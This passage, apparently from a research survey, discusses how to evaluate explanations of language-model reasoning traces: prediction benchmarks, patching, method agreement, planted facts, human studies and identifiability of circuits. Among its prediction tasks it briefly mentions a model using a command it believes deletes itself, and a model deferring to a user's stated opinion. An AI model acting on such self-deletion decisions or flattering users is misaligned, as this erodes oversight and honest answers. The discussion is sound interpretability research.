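| Controlling behaviour by intervention | The thing that researchers changed is a cause, under the tested conditions | It is not a cause, the model compensated, or the intervention missed its target |
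| Agreement between independent methods | The result doesn't come from the flaws of one method | One method is wrong, or the methods measure different things |
| Recovering an algorithm that researchers built into a model | The method can find algorithms of that kind | The method is unreliable even in an easy case |
| Helping a person with a task | People can use the explanation | The explanation is false, or true but too hard to follow |

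### Nine prediction tasks

Prediction is the easiest of these to score, because researchers can run the model and see what it does. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released a testbed of nine tasks, which extends an earlier set of five from *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*. A method gets all or part of a reasoning trace, or the activations that go with it, and has to answer a question about the model:

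- Will it stop reasoning soon?
- Will it use a command that it believes will delete it, after a user has repeatedly called its answers wrong?
- Will it later report more confidence in its decision than usual, or less?
- Did it agree with the user only because the user had stated an opinion?
- Did it follow a professor's hint, or reach the same answer independently?
- Is its answer unusual for this prompt?
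- Is its trace unusually long or short for this prompt?
- How undecided is it between the possible answers, partway through?
- Which few earlier sentences would preserve its behaviour if the others were missing?

Ivanova and colleagues wanted tasks that have a reliable right answer, can be solved in principle, offer no shortcuts, and are ones existing methods fail at. Shortcuts are easy to create by accident. In an early version of the professor task, the hint could point to a wrong answer, and a language model could do very well mostly by checking whether the answer was wrong. The researchers changed the task so that the hint always gives the right answer.

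Because a single run doesn't give a reliable label, the labels come mostly from resampling. For the tasks with two possible answers, the score is:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of "yes" cases that the method identifies, and the true negative rate is the same for "no" cases. The score is their product, so flipping a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and always answering yes scores 1 × 0 = 0. When half the cases are "yes", always answering yes would score 0.67 on F1, a more common measure.

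Most tasks have two tests, one on data like the training data (in-distribution) and one on a different kind of data (out-of-distribution). The second can expose methods that have learned an accidental feature of the training set. For example, a probe scored 0.81 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.83 at detecting whether a user's opinion had swayed the model's judgement of a moral dilemma, but both kinds of method fell to about chance when the model was judging whether comments were sarcastic. The methods still ranked cases better than their scores suggest, so some of the drop came from poorly placed thresholds.

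### When will Qwen3-32B stop reasoning?

In the stopping task, the method must predict from a partial Qwen3-32B trace whether the model will end its reasoning within the next 100 tokens. This is difficult because the model often states its answer and then keeps reasoning. In one problem about ice-cream orders, it got 16 and then checked itself 13 times without changing the answer.

To label a prefix, Ivanova and colleagues sampled 50 continuations and recorded where the model wrote the marker that ends its reasoning. They labeled the prefix "yes" if the marker came between tokens 20 and 60 in at least 45 of the 50, and "no" if it came after token 200, or never, in at least 45. They discarded all other prefixes. Each test prefix ended just before the model stated an answer, so the "no" cases also looked like endings. They also balanced the two groups by length, because otherwise a method could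 succeed by guessing that long traces are nearly over.

Every method was tested on the same 58 prefixes from mathematics puzzles, so "out-of-distribution" refers, unusually, to a difference in the probes' training data. One set of probes was trained on other mathematics puzzles, and another on chemistry, ethical dilemmas, reading comprehension and a mixture of reasoning tasks. All the probes in the second set had an AUC above 0.90. The AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing.

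GPT-5.2 read the text of the same traces and predicted whether the model would stop. When it had to answer yes or no, it answered yes 97% of the time without examples and 100% with them, although yes was correct in only half the cases. In another version, it scored each prefix from 0 to 100, and a threshold turned the score into an answer. This produced 67–76% yes answers with thresholds tuned on mathematics and 93% with thresholds tuned on chemistry.

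A method that predicts "yes" 93% of the time can predict "no" for at most 14% of the "no" cases, so it can't score above 0.14, however well it ranks the prefixes. The AUC is fairer because it doesn't depend on a threshold, and it was 0.60–0.62 for the versions tuned on mathematics. With 58 prefixes, an AUC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.07, so this small advantage over guessing is uncertain. The probes' lead is much too large to be noise.

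The comparison favours the probes, which learned from 46,160 labelled prefixes, while GPT-5.2 had a few examples or none. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge this. They also don't claim that no language model could do the task, since they tried only one, at medium effort, with a few prompts.

In a later version of the work, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, human reviewers and leading language models with optimised prompts often did no better than chance on these tasks. Narrow classifiers did best on some tasks, language models on others, and an AI agent with interpretability tools on still others. A combination of all the methods, selected on in-distribution results and scored on out-of-distribution ones, beat the human baseline on six of seven tasks.

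These results can't show how often reading fails in general, because the researchers looked for tasks on which it fails. Ivanova and colleagues explain that most of their tasks are unlike real uses because language models already do well on more realistic ones. Each task also uses traces from a single model. Some tasks may be impossible, since one trace and its activations might contain no information about how that trace compares with the model's others. But the human results count against the common practice of checking an explanation by reading the trace and seeing whether the explanation seems to fit.

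### Prediction without explanation

A critic could object that none of this concerns explanation. A linear probe multiplies several thousand activations by learned weights and adds the results. The sum may predict that Qwen3-32B is about to stop, but it doesn't explain why. A classifier based on word frequencies also did far better than GPT-5.2 on this task, and a list of weighted words hardly explains the model's reasoning.

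A predictor can also use something that merely accompanies the cause. In the task about users' opinions, when the model deferred to the user, it had usually been undecided. A classifier that used only how undecided the model was reached an AUC of 0.83, about as good as the best methods, without any information about deference. Similarly, *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) uses features of the text, such as repetition, to detect failures of reasoning, but presents this as a description of behaviour that holds however the text relates to the underlying computation.

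Prediction tests are arguably useful mainly for eliminating explanations. For example, the ice-cream trace refutes the explanation that Qwen3-32B stops once a check has confirmed its answer, because the model confirmed 16 many times and continued. The probes' success can help in finding a better explanation, because it shows that the activations contain information about stopping before the model stops.

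The test is also more demanding if the predictions have to come from the explanation itself. Researchers could give a written explanation to someone who has not seen the data and ask them to predict new cases from it. The questions could include some that no probe was trained on, such as whether the model would continue for longer if a check gave a different result. Similarly, Ivanova and colleagues say they most want methods that work on many tasks without examples from each. For the same reason, they would still consider a task useful if a specially trained probe solved it perfectly.

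This reply seems right but incomplete. A large enough network, trained on enough traces, might predict all of these things and still be as hard to understand as the model it predicts. Testing predictions can therefore rule out a bad explanation, but it isn't enough to distinguish a good explanation from a network that only predicts well.

### Interventions, agreement and planted answers

An explanation should also identify something that researchers can change. *The Tell-Tale Trace* reports that after a model failed, a general request to try again led to the same kind of failure, while an instruction aimed at the diagnosed problem redirected its reasoning. This is better evidence than a correct forecast, because a different diagnosis would have suggested a different instruction. Still, an instruction can improve a model's reasoning even if the diagnosis is wrong about what happened inside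 the network.

An intervention that doesn't change the answer is harder to interpret. *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter* (2026) used patching to estimate the share of the influence on an answer that passes through the trace. The estimate was about 0 for many general questions and up to 0.56 for some logic problems. The paper treats the remainder as a bypass, a route to the answer that avoids the written reasoning. But it also found that the trace influenced the answer in narrow ranges of layers even when the average was low, so an average near zero could hide a real effect. Similarly, an edit to the text may leave the answer unchanged because the model corrects the edit.

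Agreement between methods can support an explanation when no single method is fully reliable. Suppose two tests of a yes-or-no claim are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68). If they always make the same errors, their agreement is still right only 80% of the time. Two language models reading the same trace probably share many of their errors. Resampling and attention suppression are more independent, but their results correlated only weakly in Bogdan and colleagues' traces.

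Methods can also disagree because they measure different things, as with the classifiers that gave different rates of hint acknowledgment. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) concludes from such disagreements that faithfulness is not an objective, measurable property of a model. That seems too strong, because whether a model mentions a hint and whether it relies on the hint are separate questions, and each could have an objective answer. The problem is older than reasoning models, as *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* found that measures of faithfulness disagreed even for classifiers of tabular data.

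When there is no ground truth for judging explanations, researchers can create it by editing the model. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava edited facts inside models to produce pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations. For example, if an edit makes a model treat a singer as a lawyer, an explanation of its answer that mentions her work as a lawyer should be faithful, and one that gives her another job should be unfaithful. A good measure of faithfulness should score the first explanation higher.

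This method tests whether a measure can detect one planted fact. An equivalent test for long traces would need a model that carries out a known procedure over thousands of tokens. A small version could use the two functions that write the same list of Catalan numbers by different algorithms. An interpretability method that can't tell them apart should not be trusted to identify the procedure behind a trace. Even one that passes might fail on a model that learned its procedure in training, because learned procedures may be less tidy than planted ones.

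Problems with checkable steps, such as the word problems that Puduppully and colleagues used, do not supply the missing ground truth either. A program can check whether the steps in a trace validly lead to its answer, but not whether the model reached the answer that way.

### Does the explanation help anyone?

An explanation is worth little if nobody can use it, and people seem to struggle with raw traces. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of how people find errors in long traces, participants described the traces as too long, repetitive and badly organised. Several couldn't connect conclusions to premises when the model had corrected itself or branched off. To find errors, some checked the initial plan, others the main assumptions, and others signs of difficulty such as repetition.

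But people can like an explanation without benefiting from it. *Explaining Too Much?* compared participants who saw only a model's answer with others who also saw its full trace or a summary of it. Summaries raised trust and made the interaction more pleasant, but participants who saw them did no better than those who saw only the answer. Seeing an open model's lengthy full trace made participants do worse. People in every group greatly overestimated how well they had done.

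The reasoning traces that people find clear may also differ from those that are useful for training a model. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) trained models on four kinds of trace and had 100 people rate each kind for interpretability. Training on DeepSeek-R1's own traces produced the best-performing models, but the interpretability ratings did not match the models' performance.

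Ratings of clarity or trust therefore measure how plausible an explanation is. The summary in which the model notices the leading zero and corrects itself is a false account of the run on 66666, but it would probably get high ratings. A test of usefulness is evidence about whether an explanation is true only if a false explanation would make people fail the test, for example when they have to predict which other base-16 numbers the model will get wrong.

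### One network, many explanations

An explanation that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrow a term from statistics, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that qualifies under fixed standards. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively to test whether explanations are identifiable.

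Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to do this:

XOR = (A or B) and not (A and B)

XOR = (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two formulas have different intermediate results. When both inputs are 1, "A or B" is 1, but both brackets in the second formula are 0. One might therefore expect tests on the network's activations to rule out at least one of the formulas.

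Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly when run alone. They then interpreted each circuit as a set of logic gates by assigning each neuron a gate that fits its activations. This gave an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They tested each match with interchange interventions, the swaps used in causal abstraction, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

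The problem was worse in larger networks. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

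Some of these numbers overstate the disagreement, because they count two explanations as different if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. Someone who only wants to know the algorithm could ignore differences in location, but would still be left with both algorithms. An XOR network also has only four basic cases to get right, which limits how well the tests can tell explanations apart.

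Long traces could make the problem worse. If ten important passes each had two equally good explanations, and the choices were independent, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 explanations of the whole computation. Repetition adds more possibilities, because a later step could have taken the number 419,430 from any of several earlier sentences.

However, an explanation of a trace also has to account for much more than a final answer. If a network answered 19 in a single pass, counting digits and converting to decimal would explain the answer equally well. A trace that contains 419,430 is hard to reconcile with counting digits alone. The same weights must also produce every other token in the trace, and Méloux and colleagues found that networks trained on more tasks had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four tasks. Resampling adds further constraints, because an explanation then has to fit how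 often each answer occurs as well as what happens in one run. Long traces probably narrow down explanations at the level of sentences and strategies much more than explanations of the circuits inside each pass. Testing this would require a search like Méloux and colleagues', on a small model that writes out its steps.

### Must there be only one?

Someone who wants to know how the network really works will not be satisfied with two conflicting algorithms. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards for such cases. An explanation might have to account for every state of the network and show that the parts it leaves out make no difference. It might also have to pass several unrelated tests. They are not sure that these standards would always leave only one explanation. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying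 entities but make identical predictions.

The pragmatic alternative is to accept any explanation that lets us predict and control the model well enough for our purpose. Méloux and colleagues recount that Makelov and others warned about interventions that switch on unused pathways, and that Wu and others replied, in part, that an explanation found through such interventions can still be useful for predicting and manipulating the model.

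As with proxy tasks, this reply works only within the range of cases researchers have tested. If they find a new case where two explanations disagree, they should test it. If no possible case would separate them, it is unclear what else we would learn by choosing between them.

A sensible compromise is to require uniqueness only for the claim in question. Suppose that a thousand explanations of the run on 66666 pass every test, and all of them include the decimal conversion as a cause of the answer, but they disagree about how the network multiplies 6 by 4,096. The evidence would then support the claim about the conversion but not any claim about the multiplication.

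### A protocol for testing one claim

A careful study would start with a claim narrow enough to be refuted. In the trace on 66666, one replacement for sentence 13 gave the first digit in binary, 0110, which shows the leading zero, but that run failed. Perhaps converting to decimal helps the model more than seeing the zero does, and researchers could test this.

1. **State the claim and its level.** When R1-Distill-Qwen-14B counts the binary digits of a five-digit base-16 number, it succeeds more often after proposing to convert to decimal than after writing the first digit in binary, because the conversion makes it give up the quick answer of 20. This is a claim about sentences and about the model's runs in general, not about circuits or one trace.
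2. **Fix the unit beforehand.** The unit is one sentence. The researchers write down what counts as a proposal to convert before they see any final answers, since otherwise they could keep adjusting the definition until an effect appeared. They use sentences that the model itself produces at that point, to avoid provoking repairs.
3. **Estimate the noise ceiling.** With 100 continuations after each kind of sentence, the measured difference for one number has a standard error of up to about seven percentage points. The researchers can use half the continuations to predict the other half, as Du and colleagues did, and treat the result as the best score available.
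4. **Test on new prompts.** They choose 20 new numbers that start with a digit from 1 to 7, where the quick answer is wrong. They add 20 that start with a digit from 8 to F, which have no leading zero, so 20 is right and the advantage of converting should mostly disappear. At 100 continuations for each kind of sentence, this takes 8,000 continuations, or about 17 million tokens if each is half as long as an average trace.
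5. **Compare with simply reading the trace.** People and language models see the text so far and the two possible next sentences, and predict which leads to the right answer more often. They should get some solved examples, so that a badly placed threshold doesn't make them look worse than they are. If they do as well as the explanation, the explanation has added nothing to what a reader could already tell.
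6. **Name the result that would refute the claim.** The researchers might decide in advance to reject it if converting has an average advantage of less than ten points on the first group of numbers. They should also reject the stated reason if the advantage is just as large on the second group, because there the model has no wrong answer of 20 to give up.
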